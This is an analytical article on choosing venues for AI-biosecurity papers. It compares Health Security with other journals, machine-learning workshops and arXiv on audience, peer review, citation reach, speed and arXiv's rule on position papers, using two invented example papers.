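# Publishing AI-biosecurity research in Health Security and public-health journals

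## Health Security and the other places an AI-biosecurity paper can appear

Biosecurity is protection against the deliberate or accidental release of harmful biological agents such as viruses, bacteria and toxins. An artificial intelligence (AI) chatbot that explains laboratory technique well might help someone make a weapon, and similar software might help a health agency spot an outbreak early or design a vaccine. Papers on these risks and benefits, called AI-biosecurity papers here, come from virologists, lawyers, policy analysts and machine-learning researchers, who usually publish in different places.

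An author can submit an AI-biosecurity paper to a public-health journal, a general science journal, or a machine-learning conference or workshop. The author can also post it directly on arXiv, a public server for preprints. Preprints are papers posted before peer review, the check by outside specialists that a journal arranges before accepting a paper. The choice of venue affects who reads the paper, who checks it and how soon it comes out. It also affects what happens to any dangerous detail, which matters because much of this work is dual-use research, meaning legitimate research whose results someone could also use to cause harm. Even a well-meant paper can create an information hazard, a risk that comes from spreading true information. Authors can limit that risk through managed access, which means giving sensitive data, code or models only to people whose identity and purpose they have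 checked.

Suppose two papers are ready to submit. The first is a policy analysis. Its author compares the rules that governments might set for biological AI models (those trained on biological data such as DNA or protein sequences, not general chatbots). It contains no experiment and ends with recommendations to officials. The second is an experiment. Its authors recruit people with no laboratory training, give half of them a chatbot, set everyone the same biology tasks and measure how much the chatbot helps, which researchers call "uplift".

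Researchers have run large experiments on whether large language models, the technology behind chatbots, help novices with biology. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial that ran for eight weeks, with 39 four-hour sessions in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. One group of novices had language models, and the other had only the internet. The team registered the trial before it began, and an advisory board of specialists in biosecurity, virology and national security assessed the ethical risks of publishing before authorising release. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested novices only on computer-based tasks and found that language models raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. Both teams posted their results on arXiv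 in February 2026.

### The journal and its editors

Among public-health journals, the obvious candidate for either invented paper is *Health Security*, which is peer-reviewed and appears every two months. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (the Center), a research and policy institute in Baltimore, edits it. The journal began in early 2003 as *Biosecurity and Bioterrorism*, a little over a year after someone mailed anthrax spores to American news offices and senators. SafetyLit, an index of safety research, lists articles from the journal's first decade on the statistics of bioterrorism risk, farm emergencies and a national disaster medical system, along with two studies of how life-science journals handled dual-use papers.

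The journal took its present name in February 2015. According to the announcement, PR Newswire's *Biosecurity and Bioterrorism Is Now Health Security* (2015), the field had broadened to include pandemics, natural disasters, foodborne outbreaks, and chemical and nuclear accidents. In the same announcement, which was its own publicity, the Center claimed readers in more than 90 countries, including policymakers and legislators, but didn't say how many readers there were. The drawback for an author writing about AI and biological weapons is that the journal, once titled solely for that subject, now also covers topics such as hurricanes and hospital planning.

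Thomas Inglesby, the physician who directs the Center, is editor-in-chief, and Kathleen Fox is managing editor. In 2024 the *Editorial Board* page of Mary Ann Liebert, then the publisher, listed 25 associate editors, all at the Center, and three visiting associate editors from elsewhere. The wider board included Anthony Fauci, the former US senator Gary Hart and the president of Taiwan's Centers for Disease Control, along with many physicians and a law professor. Nobody on the board had a listed post in machine learning. The editors can recruit outside referees, so the chatbot experiment could still get a competent review, but its authors would be wise to suggest reviewers who know how to test a language model. *Biosecurity Assessments for Emerging Transdisciplinary Biotechnologies* (2024) raises a similar concern beyond this journal, saying that published analyses of AI risk in the life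 sciences are "not always informed by true experts in computer science".

### Scope, length and ownership

The Center's list of subjects for the journal includes epidemics, mass-casualty planning, the protection of agriculture, military and intelligence roles in biodefence, and communication with the public. The list does not mention AI, but "scientific, medical, and policy advancements" against epidemics is broad enough to include it. Mary Ann Liebert's *Health Security* page gives the intended audience as policymakers, homeland security experts, and people who manage emergencies, plan for public-health crises or study the safety of food and drugs. It does not mention machine-learning researchers. MEDLINE, PubMed, Scopus and the Social Sciences Citation Index all cover the journal, so health researchers will find its articles in an ordinary search. The Center lists no databases that specialise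 in computer science.

The best guide to length is the Center's *Call for Papers* for two special features in 2025. It allowed 2,500 words for a commentary, 4,000 for a case study and 5,000 for original research, excluding the abstract, tables, figures and references. The policy paper could be submitted as a full article or, at half the length, as a commentary. The chatbot experiment would have to be a research article, and 5,000 words is tight for explaining a trial with several tasks, a registered protocol and a statistical plan, so much of the detail would end up in tables.

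One of those special features marked 50 years of the Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans such weapons. The editors asked, among other things, how the treaty could keep up as biology expands into "adjacent technical fields". A paper on biological AI models would have suited that call. Authors who can submit to such a call have an advantage, since the editors have already decided that the topic belongs in the journal. The other feature covered indoor air quality.

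Authors should check these limits against Sage's current instructions, because old Liebert pages still describe *Health Security* and its submission rules. Sage bought Mary Ann Liebert, the journal's previous publisher, in December 2024. In the announcement carried in NISO's *Sage Acquires Mary Ann Liebert, Inc* (2024), the companies promised that the journals would keep the Liebert name. But the ISSN transfer record (2025), an entry in the international registry of journal numbers, lists Sage as the receiving publisher of *Health Security*, effective 11 December 2024. The entry dates only from November 2025, but by then the journal's articles carried Sage's identifiers, as the record for Drake, Bahl and colleagues (2025) in the last issue of that year's volume confirms.

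Some of the journal's articles require a subscription. Journal Metrics' *Health Security* profile, which draws on the open database OpenAlex, lists 759 works for 2016 to 2025 and 374 free works over roughly the last ten years, so about half are free to read. The profile lists no author fee, but OpenAlex may just lack the figure, so an author whose funder requires open access should ask Sage for the price before submitting.

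### Its size and citation record

*Health Security* is a small journal. OpenAlex lists 52 works published in it in 2025, compared with 109 in 2020, the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic, and an average of 78 a year from 2021 to 2024.

Two citation averages are in circulation, and they look as if they belonged to different journals. Mary Ann Liebert advertised an impact factor of 3.3 for 2022, a figure from the data company Clarivate. Journal Metrics gives a score of 1.1 for 2026. Both rest on the same simple fraction:

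average = (citations received in one year by works from the two years before) ÷ (number of those works)

The 2026 score is the number of citations in 2025 to works from 2023 and 2024, divided by the number of those works. There were 157 works, so a score of 1.1 comes to roughly 170 citations.

Part of the gap arises because Clarivate uses its own database and leaves editorials out of the denominator, whereas editorials make up about a tenth of what OpenAlex counts for this journal. Timing probably explains more, because the 2022 impact factor covers papers from 2020 and 2021, when researchers were writing about COVID-19 and citing one another quickly. Citations per paper may well have fallen since, but the two numbers don't show a drop of two thirds. Clarivate released new impact factors in June 2026, and those are the better source for an author who needs to quote one.

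An average also doesn't show how much papers vary. Of the journal's 313 works from 2021 to 2024, 15% rank among the most-cited tenth of comparable papers worldwide, above the 10% expected by chance. Its median paper scores 0.86 on a scale where 1.0 is the world average for the field and year. Journal Metrics treats this as below par, which seems a little harsh, because a few heavily cited papers pull the world average above the typical paper's score in most journals.

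These figures can't predict how a new paper on AI would do, because the journal has published so few AI papers. They also miss some readers, since an official who copies a recommendation from the policy paper into a memo doesn't add to its citation count.

### AI papers in Health Security

OpenAlex classifies 79 of those 313 works under disaster response and management, the journal's largest topic. Global security and public health is second with 43, and smaller topics include disease surveillance (14) and vaccine hesitancy (10). None of the ten largest topics, the smallest of which has five works, is an AI topic. Software assigns these labels and could easily file an article on AI policy under global security, so the true number of AI papers may be somewhat higher, but AI is still a minor subject in the journal.

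The clearest precedent, O'Brien and Nelson's *Assessing the risks posed by the convergence of artificial intelligence and biotechnology* (2020), predates the wide use of chatbots. It starts from the premise that a specialist in either field alone is unlikely to see the risks that arise where the two meet. O'Brien and Nelson set out criteria for judging such risks, tested three published risk-assessment frameworks against them, applied the frameworks to examples and proposed a hybrid of their own. They ran no experiment, so the precedent helps the policy paper more than the chatbot experiment. Methods papers of this sort fit well within the journal's interests, as shown by its special feature on *Approaches to Assessing and Managing Health Security Risks*, edited by Crystal Watson of the Center.

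AI researchers have also used a second 2020 article in the journal, although it was not about AI. In it, Anders Sandberg and Cassidy Nelson described biological risk as a chain of steps, each of which an attacker must complete. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) uses that chain to examine what language models and biological AI models might change. This suggests that at least some people who write for a computing audience read *Health Security*.

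### Neighbouring journals

Several other journals take the same kind of paper, and at least one has published one quickly. *Responsible AI in biotechnology* (Wheeler, 2025) was submitted to *Frontiers in Bioengineering and Biotechnology* on 30 November 2024, accepted on 3 January and published on 5 February, 67 days after submission. This is only one paper, and there are too few dated records for *Health Security* to calculate an average there. Frontiers also publishes the names of its editors and reviewers. Wheeler's editor and one of the two reviewers worked at the US Department of Health and Human Services. The other reviewer was Gerald Epstein of RAND, a policy research organisation, who also appeared on *Health Security*'s editorial board. Authors can evidently get reviewers who work in policy without submitting to *Health Security*.

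Frontiers accepts policy articles only if they are relevant to bioengineering and biotechnology, according to *Insights In Biosafety & Biosecurity 2024/2025*. The invented policy paper would meet this condition. Masisi, Atsama Amougou and colleagues (2026) published a comparable analysis of priorities for Africa there in August, titled *Governing synthetic biology and artificial intelligence (AI) convergence*. Frontiers has also run a collection on the subject, *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Biosecurity*, with a deadline in February 2026.

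The *Journal of Biosafety and Biosecurity* received its first impact factor, 3.5, in June 2026, according to KeAi's *Journal of Biosafety and Biosecurity Achieves CiteScore 8.2* (2026). That is close to the old figure for *Health Security*, but the two are based on citations three years apart. The *Journal of Biosafety and Biosecurity* is also taking final manuscripts until 31 December 2026 for its *Special issue on recent advances in biosecurity*, on the governance of emerging technologies. *Applied Biosafety* serves laboratory safety professionals, and its call *Biosafety and Biosecurity for Potential Pandemic Pathogens* asked for papers on how AI will affect dual-use research. *Global Biosecurity*, from UNSW Sydney, promises to publish most rapid reports within four to eight weeks, but neither invented paper would qualify because, according to the journal's *About the Journal* page, these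 are reports on outbreaks.

Biology and general science journals offer a wider readership. *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models* (Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2025) is probably the published paper most similar to the invented policy paper. It appeared in *PLOS Computational Biology*, and its last author is Inglesby, the editor of *Health Security*. *Governing the AI–biotech convergence* (Trump, Cummings and colleagues, 2026) appeared in *EMBO Reports*, a journal for molecular biologists, and its team includes staff of the US Army Corps of Engineers and the European Commission. *AI and biosecurity: The need for governance*, which is on the Center's *AIxBio* list, appeared in August 2024 in the Policy Forum of *Science*, a section for short policy essays.

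| Journal | Main readers | AI-biosecurity paper or call | Free to read |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Health Security* | Preparedness specialists, security and health officials | O'Brien and Nelson | About half |
| *Applied Biosafety* | Laboratory biosafety professionals | Call on pandemic pathogens and dual-use research | Partly |
| *Global Biosecurity* | First responders, policymakers, epidemic researchers | Policy analysis within its scope | Yes |
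| *Frontiers in Bioengineering and Biotechnology* | Bioengineers and biotechnologists | Wheeler; Masisi and colleagues | Yes |
| *Journal of Biosafety and Biosecurity* | Biosafety and biosecurity researchers | Special issue open to the end of 2026 | Yes |
| *PLOS Computational Biology* | Computational biologists | Pannu and colleagues | Yes |
| *Science*, Policy Forum | Scientists of all fields, science-policy staff | *AI and biosecurity: The need for governance* | Partly |

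### Conferences, workshops and arXiv

Machine-learning conferences such as NeurIPS and ICML choose full papers once a year by competitive peer review, and their audience is the people who build and test AI models. A workshop is usually a one-day event alongside such a conference, with lighter review. Many workshops are non-archival, meaning their papers don't count as formally published and authors can usually submit them elsewhere later. arXiv makes preprints public without peer review, often months before the formal version. Peppin and colleagues posted a preprint in December 2024, six months before the paper came out in conference proceedings.

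## Does a public-health journal reach the people who make biosecurity policy?

A preprint can be public within days, so authors who take the slower route through *Health Security* need a reason. The usual one is its readers. Spelled out, the argument has three premises:

1. Biosecurity officials and their advisers read the journal.
2. They give a peer-reviewed, indexed article more weight than a preprint.
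3. They would not meet the paper by another route.

Readership alone doesn't show that a journal helped a paper reach officials. They might read every issue and still have heard about the paper months earlier from a colleague, in which case the author gained little by waiting for publication. Research on how policymakers find studies, and the sources their advisers cite, are better evidence than a publisher's advertising, which can't settle the question.

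### How policymakers find research

*A systematic review of barriers to and facilitators of the use of evidence* (Oliver, Innvar and colleagues, 2014) covers 145 studies, most of them on health policy, from about 60 countries. It counts how many studies included each factor that helps or hinders officials in using research. The most common barrier was poor access to research or poor dissemination of it (63 studies), followed by findings that were unclear, irrelevant or unreliable (54) and bad timing (42). Contact and collaboration between researchers and policymakers helped in 98 studies, over two thirds of the total.

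*Health Security* has a mixed record by these measures. Peer review should make a paper more reliable, and editors may make it clearer. But about half of the journal's articles require a subscription, and cost was also among the five most common barriers. By contrast, anyone can read a preprint for free as soon as it is posted. A few of the studies also listed the pressure on researchers to publish in peer-reviewed journals as a barrier, because it gave them different priorities from the officials they hoped to help.

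The review is limited evidence on this question. In 109 of the studies, researchers recorded what people perceived, and only 11 reported observations of what officials did. Oliver and colleagues also stopped searching in 2012, before preprints became common in biology, so they could not compare preprints with journal articles.

Officials may not read single studies of either kind anyway. Petkovic, Welch and colleagues (2018) report in *Do evidence summaries increase health policy‐makers' use of evidence from systematic reviews?* that policymakers have been moving from single studies to systematic reviews, which have a lower risk of bias. Because these reviews are often long and technical, research groups have started writing short summaries of them. An official is therefore more likely to encounter the invented chatbot experiment as a line in a briefing than as a journal article, so the people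 who write briefings are the ones to watch.

### What two advisory bodies cited

Advisers' sources are easier to trace than officials' because advisers publish their references. The US government used a 2023 executive order to request the National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025), an expert committee's study of how AI changes biological risk. Its five chapters list 191 sources, counting a work once for each chapter that lists it. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, which sits at the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, published the much shorter *Artificial Intelligence* in July 2026 to add AI to its list of technology priorities for biodefence. The document's seven endnotes contain ten sources.

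| Text | All sources | *Health Security* | Other journals | Preprints | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| National Academies: introduction | 13 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 3 |
| National Academies: AI in biological design | 30 | 0 | 12 | 13 | 5 |
| National Academies: risks | 60 | 0 | 38 | 9 | 13 |
| National Academies: defensive uses | 46 | 0 | 37 | 4 | 5 |
| National Academies: data | 42 | 0 | 21 | 3 | 18 |
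| Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense | 10 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 6 |

"Everything else" in the Academies' lists is mostly conference papers and government documents, plus one think-tank report, from RAND. In the Commission's endnotes, it is three OpenAI web pages, two items from the Commission itself and an open letter.

*Health Security* thus supplied two of 201 sources, and neither gives much support to the reports' arguments. The Academies' committee cited a three-page 2020 article by Titus, van Opstal and Rozo for the background point that the Department of Defense had made biotechnology a modernisation priority. The Commission cited O'Brien and Nelson's 2020 article on AI and biotechnology beside its complaint that the United States has "woefully underinvested" in the capacity to evaluate AI's biological risks, but an article from 2020 can't show what the country has spent since.

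The committee's scope explains some of this. The National Academies committee was studying what biological AI models can do and left out general chatbots, so most of its sources are technical biology that *Health Security* would never publish. Its sources on misuse are a fairer test. It cited the RAND report, a study by OpenAI and a 2023 preprint by Soice and colleagues on whether language models could help someone plan or carry out an attack. It cited an article in *Applied Biosafety* on the regulation of DNA orders. *Health Security* covers these subjects or easily could, but the committee found its sources elsewhere.

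Both texts cite a *Health Security* article and a second work by one of its authors, published elsewhere. The committee cited Titus's work on arXiv, and the Commission cited Nelson's in *Frontiers in Bioengineering and Biotechnology*. Two cases prove little, but they fit what Oliver and colleagues found about personal contact. The drafters may have been following particular researchers, regardless of where they published.

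A citation shows that someone used a source, but not that the source influenced them. Drafters often add a reference to support a sentence they have already written, and they can be persuaded by work they never cite. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense says that in controlled trials, people with modest scientific backgrounds produced better plans for acquiring biological weapons when they had a leading AI model. This is probably the Commission's most alarming evidence, and it comes from the same kind of research as the invented chatbot experiment. The trials influenced the Commission, but the sentence describing them has no endnote.

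Congress has its own research staff, whose briefs may matter more to legislators than either of these texts. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026), updated in November, discusses White House policies, several bills, documents from OpenAI and Anthropic, and an open letter about DNA synthesis, but names no journal articles. The brief has no reference list, so the staff may have read dozens of articles, but they evidently didn't think their readers needed to know about them.

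The claim that officials and advisers read *Health Security* is therefore true in a weak sense. Some advisers do find articles in it, including one on AI, but two citations don't show that anyone reads every issue. This conclusion rests on only two reference lists, and a larger count could change it. Authors with access to Overton, a database of citations in policy documents, could count citations to *Health Security* and similar journals before choosing where to publish.

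### Does peer review give a paper more weight?

The National Academies' committee seems to have cited each field's work in whatever form it was published, rather than favoring peer-reviewed journals. It cited 117 journal articles and 30 preprints overall, but the mix varied by chapter. In the chapter on AI in biological design, which draws heavily on machine learning, it cited 13 preprints and 12 journal articles. In the chapter on disease surveillance and vaccines, it cited four preprints and 37 journal articles. Machine-learning researchers rely on preprints far more than vaccine researchers do.

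The National Academies knew the weaknesses of preprints. In the chapter on data, they describe how an attacker could post a paper with falsified drug data on a preprint server, where AI developers might collect it for training.

Advisers have cited both the preprint and the journal article from Bruce Wittmann and colleagues' work on screening DNA orders. The team posted the preprint in December 2024, and the Academies' committee cited it in its 2025 report, before *Science* published the peer-reviewed article in October 2025. The Commission cited the journal article in July 2026. If this case is typical, peer review improves a paper's standing, but advisers will use a paper without it.

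The premise still has some merit. The committee's members were specialists who can judge a preprint for themselves, but many officials can't. Of the studies that Oliver and colleagues reviewed, 26 named policymakers' lack of research skills as a barrier. For a busy official with a law degree, peer review may be the only available sign of a paper's quality. But this seems plausible for any peer-reviewed journal, so it gives an author a reason to seek peer review, though not much reason to choose *Health Security*.

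### How the Center gets its own AI work to officials

The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's publication record is the best test of whether officials would miss a paper published outside *Health Security*, because the same people edit the journal and try to influence AI policy. As of July 2026, the Center's AI page listed 12 publications and preprints, with titles and dates but no journal names. Two are the papers already mentioned from *PLOS Computational Biology* and *Science*, and the Center labels a third a preprint, so at most nine could have appeared in *Health Security*. The number is probably well below that, since one title, on Europe's AI law, reads like an opinion piece, and another appears twice, in August 2024 and February 2026, perhaps as a draft and then a finished article.

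The Center for Health Security's wider output follows a similar pattern. In June 2025, the first eight articles on its *Publications* page included one from *Health Security* and six from other journals, in fields such as law, infectious disease and critical care. The eighth was listed without a journal name.

Editors of *Health Security* who publish AI research elsewhere may doubt that their own journal reaches the people who matter for AI, and they know its readership better than anyone. They may also want to avoid the conflict of interest in submitting to their own journal, which is hard to do at *Health Security* because nearly all the associate editors are the Center's own staff. Or they may have wanted biologists who build AI models to read the paper, or had co-authors from another field who preferred a journal their colleagues know. None of these reasons reflects badly on the quality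 of *Health Security*. But only the conflict of interest doesn't weaken the case for publishing there, because authors who went elsewhere to find different readers must have thought *Health Security* would not reach them.

The Center also sends its work directly to the government. Its AI page lists 13 policy documents, nine of which respond to official requests for comment or to drafts. The others are two summaries, a guide to the White House's AI Action Plan and testimony that the Center's director gave in November 2023. The page also links to testimony from December 2025 on biosecurity where AI and biology meet. One of the summaries gives officials a two-page version of a preprint on which biological capabilities evaluators of AI models should test for first. The Center released the preprint on 25 June 2024 and the summary on 10 July, without waiting for a journal to publish the work.

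Researchers can reach advisers without publishing a paper. In October 2024, the vaccine researcher Jason McLellan told the National Academies' committee that experts designing an mpox vaccine could not at first use AlphaFold 3, a protein-structure model, because its developers had restricted work on certain viruses. They got access after several weeks. The Academies used the episode to show that security controls can delay legitimate research, and credited his presentation in a footnote.

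A well-known institute can reach policymakers more easily than a doctoral student, whom a congressional committee is unlikely to invite. For an unknown author, an article in *Health Security* may be the best available introduction to people who work in preparedness. But anyone can answer a public request for comment and attach a preprint, and the agency's staff will then at least have the paper while they are drafting.

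### Where AI policy is made

One objection to publishing in a public-health journal is that AI institutes and technology agencies make much of the relevant policy, and their staff are more likely to read arXiv. The Center's own correspondence supports this. Four of its nine responses went to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency for technical standards, or to the AI Safety Institute inside it. Others went to the Department of Energy and to a commission on biotechnology and national security, and none went to a health agency. An October 2024 national security memorandum, summarised by the National Academies, also gave the AI Safety Institute the lead in testing AI models for biological risks.

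Many of the rules with practical force still apply to laboratories and their suppliers. The Congressional Research Service describes two from 2026. A July policy on high-risk life-science research covers plans to make certain dangerous agents, including agents first designed on a computer, but not most purely computational work. A November policy requires anyone with federal life-science funding to buy synthetic DNA from certified suppliers. Its duties fall on suppliers and customers, not necessarily on AI developers. The officials and biosafety staff who apply such rules are much closer to the journal's intended readers.

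Which audience matters more depends on the recommendation. If the invented policy paper proposes tests that developers should run before releasing a biological AI model, its main audience is at NIST, which *Health Security* reaches indirectly. If it proposes changes to how laboratories order DNA or report risky experiments, the journal makes more sense. The chatbot experiment is mainly relevant to the testers, though health officials would want to know the result.

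### The journal's independence

The other objection is that a journal may look partial when the institute that edits it also campaigns for particular policies. The Center has told several agencies what rules it wants for AI, and its staff have published proposals for governing biological data. In three of the studies that Oliver and colleagues reviewed, policymakers placed more value on researchers who were clearly non-partisan, and others described professional bodies as a barrier when people saw them as political or biased.

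Outside referees and a wider editorial board whose members mostly work elsewhere partly address the concern that the Center has its own opinions on policy. The Commission's endnotes also suggest that these opinions are unlikely to deter advisers from citing the journal, since advisers already cite a company on the uses of its own product. Three of the ten sources are pages from OpenAI, two of them about a model that the company built for life-science research.

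The suspicion could still hurt a paper in a dispute. If the policy paper recommends controls on biological data much like those the Center's staff have proposed, an official who opposes such controls could dismiss it as the Center's own view, however carefully the referees had read it. The same paper would be harder to dismiss if it appeared in *PLOS Computational Biology*. An author who disagrees with the Center may worry instead that the editors will be unsympathetic. Journals don't publish acceptance rates by viewpoint, so outsiders can't tell whether that worry is justified. Before submitting, the author can ask the managing editor whether one of the visiting associate editors from another institution could handle the paper.

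## Credibility and speed at machine-learning conferences and on arXiv

People can mean different things by "credibility". An official might distrust a journal because of the institute behind it, and a computer scientist might distrust it because they have never heard of it. Authors who call a machine-learning venue "more credible" could mean that its reviewers are competent to check the method, that the intended readers respect it, or that a paper there will help them get a job or a promotion. A venue can easily have one of these advantages without the others.

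Expert review of the method matters most for the chatbot experiment. Few readers could repeat a trial with dozens of novices, so they have to trust that somebody qualified looked for mistakes. The policy paper has less to check, and an official can follow its reasoning and disagree with it unaided. Its authors therefore gain more from a venue that officials respect than from expert review.

AI researchers respect arXiv itself more than most people in public health would expect. In Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026), Reese Richardson, who studies research integrity at Northwestern University, argues that arXiv is taking over the role of journals and conferences in AI, so that having a complete paper there "can itself be a status-conferring accomplishment". The researchers who ran the chatbot experiment therefore lose little standing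 among model developers by posting only a preprint, though they would lose more with a health department.

How much a conference paper helps a researcher's career depends on the employer. A computer science department will usually recognise a main-conference paper at NeurIPS as a serious achievement, while a school of public health may look for indexed journal articles and not know how to judge a conference paper. Co-authors from both fields can reasonably want different venues for the same paper, and they should agree on one before formatting it.

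### What reviewers from each field can miss

If *Health Security* sent the chatbot experiment to two specialists in epidemic preparedness, they would probably check the randomisation, consent forms and statistics well, since medical trials need the same things. But they might not think to ask how often the chatbot refused to answer, which can change the result a great deal. Suppose novices alone get 10% of the questions right, and the chatbot raises this to 30% when it cooperates but refuses half the questions. Overall accuracy is then 20%, a gain of ten points. With refusals switched off, the same model would have produced a gain of 20 points. A paper that confuses the effect of the product as sold with what the model can do could mislead a regulator in either direction.

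Machine-learning reviewers routinely look for other faults that are just as easy to overlook. The test questions may have been in the model's training data, in which case the model is partly recalling answers. The team may have tested a weak model when a stronger one was available, or used another AI model to mark the answers without checking its marks against a human expert's.

The same reviewers are weaker on the biology. They may accept a written test as a measure of laboratory skill, although many people can describe a technique and still fail at it. Of the two trials of novices published in February 2026, only one took place in a laboratory. Reviewers also have to know whether the answer key is right and whether the tasks normally hold people back, because even a large gain from a chatbot means little on a step that most novices manage anyway.

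*Biosecurity Assessments for Emerging Transdisciplinary Biotechnologies* complains of missing expertise in both biology and computer science, and adds that the results of such analyses are often hard to confirm independently. Authors can help by suggesting one reviewer from each field, whatever the venue.

A committee drawn from both biosecurity and computing still doesn't guarantee expert reviews. CyberBio26, a 2026 workshop on the security of biological data, software and equipment, had organisers from both fields, according to its *Organization* page. In its *Instructions for Reviewers*, the workshop told reviewers who felt poorly matched to a paper to do their best and tell the chairs in confidence. This rule is sensible in a small field with few reviewers, but an author could get a favourable review from someone who had privately admitted to being a poor match for the paper.

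### Two workshops for AI-biosecurity papers

NeurIPS's *Biosecurity Safeguards for Generative AI* (2025) was a one-day workshop in San Diego, with submissions due on 29 August and decisions on 22 September. *NeurIPS 2025 Workshop on Biosecurity Safeguards for Generative AI* (2025) links to every accepted paper, including six talks and 32 posters. Most were technical, such as tests of protein models or methods for removing dangerous knowledge from a model. But three posters had "Position" or "Perspective" in their titles, and one of the six talks was a warning about combining AI and biology without safeguards, so either invented paper could plausibly have been accepted.

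In return, the authors mostly got an audience. At NeurIPS, each talk had a strict five-minute limit, and the two poster sessions lasted 40 and 35 minutes. The invited speakers, who included Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI, and Russ Altman of Stanford, had about half an hour each. A doctoral student with a poster could meet people there who don't read public-health journals. *workshops and mini conferences* (2016), a blog post comparing workshop formats, suggests that many people at NeurIPS go only to the workshops, though that was one attendee's impression from a decade ago.

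The workshop's review was much lighter than a main conference's. Reviewers and organisers had 24 days for the whole process, whereas ICLR 2025, another large machine-learning conference, gave reviewers three weeks to write their reviews and three more for discussion with the authors before asking for final recommendations. One talk and two posters on the workshop's programme came entirely from members of the organising team, though they may well have left the decisions on those submissions to others. Authors who worry about submitting to a journal edited by the Center would face much the same problem at the workshop. At CyberBio26, too, two of the programme chairs were co-authors of an accepted presentation.

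The main difference between CyberBio26 and the NeurIPS workshop is that CyberBio26 papers go into the companion proceedings of the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, according to CyberBio26's *Workshop Proceedings* (2026). The symposium is a major computer-security conference, and the companion proceedings are its separate volume for workshop papers. IEEE Xplore, the database engineers use to search for literature, indexes them. The author therefore gets a permanent, citable publication, which may matter to a hiring committee. CyberBio26's *Call for Papers* allowed up to ten pages for original research with a full evaluation and five for a position paper, not counting references and appendices. The chatbot experiment would suit the longer format.

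The policy paper would fit as a position paper, but acceptance would be weaker evidence that it is accurate. Reviewers of research papers had to check that the methods were sound and that the results supported the conclusions. The instructions for position papers called for very novel ideas and readable writing, with no emphasis on scientific results. An official who sees such a paper described as "peer-reviewed" could easily assume that the reviewers checked it more strictly than they did.

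People who test AI models seem content with workshop papers. SecureBio, a non-profit that builds biology tests for AI, had two accepted at the NeurIPS workshop, ABC-Bench as a talk and ABLE as a poster. Both measure how well AI agents carry out biological tasks, including with protein-design software. In its *2025 in Review*, SecureBio reports that several of its evaluations went to NeurIPS and that assessors have used them in "multiple real assessments". This is SecureBio's own account, but it is believable because evaluators can run a test themselves and see whether it works. A respected venue matters more for policy papers, because readers can't check a policy recommendation that way.

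### How long the wait is, and what expires

The workshops decide quickly, but so do some journals.

| Venue | Submission or deadline | Decision | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS biosecurity workshop | 29 August 2025 | 22 September 2025 | 24 |
| CyberBio26 | 28 February 2026 | 27 March 2026 | 27 |
| *Frontiers in Bioengineering and Biotechnology* (Wheeler) | 30 November 2024 | 3 January 2025 | 34 |
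| *BMJ Global Health* (Kuchipudi and colleagues) | 7 July 2025 | 5 November 2025 | 121 |

*The nexus of artificial intelligence and virology* (Kuchipudi, Norris and colleagues, 2025), a commentary with no experiment, was the slowest of the four, taking four months to be accepted. The table also understates how long workshops take, because a journal accepts submissions all year and a workshop has one deadline. For the 2026 workshops, NeurIPS (2026) again suggested 29 August for submissions and required decisions by 29 September. An author who finished a paper in early September would have waited almost a year for the next round, if the organisers ran the workshop again.

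Longer gaps between an early version and a journal article are common. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security lists "AIxBio: Opportunities to Strengthen Health Security" twice, more than 18 months apart. These may be an early version and the journal article, but the list doesn't label either entry. A clearer example is the DNA-screening study by Bruce Wittmann and colleagues, which was a preprint for about ten months before *Science* published it.

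How much a delay hurts depends on what the paper claims. A claim like "the best available chatbot gives novices no useful help" can be out of date before a referee reads it, since developers release new models every few months. A finding that a chatbot did help lasts longer, because later models will usually be at least as capable, although developers may have added safeguards. The trial's design lasts longest, because another team can reuse the tasks, scoring and statistical plan on a new model, with the old result as a baseline. The title of the February 2026 laboratory trial usefully includes "Mid-2025", so readers know which generation of models the result covers.

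Policy papers can also become outdated. On 9 September 2024 the Center sent NIST comments on draft guidance about the misuse of powerful AI models, and by 15 March 2025 it was commenting on the second draft. An article about the first draft that spent four months in review and two in production would have appeared just as NIST moved on to the second. The delay wouldn't have hurt a more general argument, such as one that governments should control biological data more tightly than software.

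### arXiv's rule on review and position papers

Posting a paper on arXiv makes it public before the journal finishes its review. This still works for the chatbot experiment but may not for the policy paper, because in October 2025 arXiv tightened its rules for review articles, which survey existing research, and position papers, which argue for a view. Its computer science section now takes either kind only with proof that a journal or conference has accepted the paper after peer review. 404 Media reported that arXiv was receiving hundreds of review articles a month, many of them easy to produce with a language model, and that arXiv called most of them little more than annotated bibliographies.

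The Decoder notes that this is technically not a new rule, since moderators had only ever accepted such papers at their discretion. In 2025, they largely stopped making exceptions. *moderating principles* (2022), a blog post about arXiv's computer science section, had already said that short proposals without results don't qualify as scholarly articles, even if a workshop has published them. Acceptance at a workshop generally isn't enough, because arXiv considers workshop review less rigorous than ordinary peer review. Publication in the formal proceedings of CyberBio26 might persuade a moderator, but authors can't count on it.

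Whether the invented policy paper counts as a position paper is a matter of judgement. It ends with recommendations, which suggests that it does, but it also compares rules that governments might adopt, and The Decoder reports that research on the social effects of technology is exempt. The authors could improve their chances by choosing the rules by a stated method, scoring each against the same criteria and reporting the results before recommending anything, which would probably also make the paper better. Choosing another section of arXiv is less promising, since moderators can reclassify a paper, and *Policies for specific content types* lists opinion pieces, proposals for future research and very short work among the things that arXiv as a whole does not usually accept.

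Before the rule, in July 2024, Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues (2024) posted *Prioritizing High-Consequence Biological Capabilities in Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence Models*, the policy preprint that the Center summarised for officials, on arXiv. Some of the same people published a related article in *PLOS Computational Biology* the following May. Today, researchers might have to get a similar paper accepted by a journal before posting it on arXiv, so the arXiv version would no longer come out ahead of peer review.

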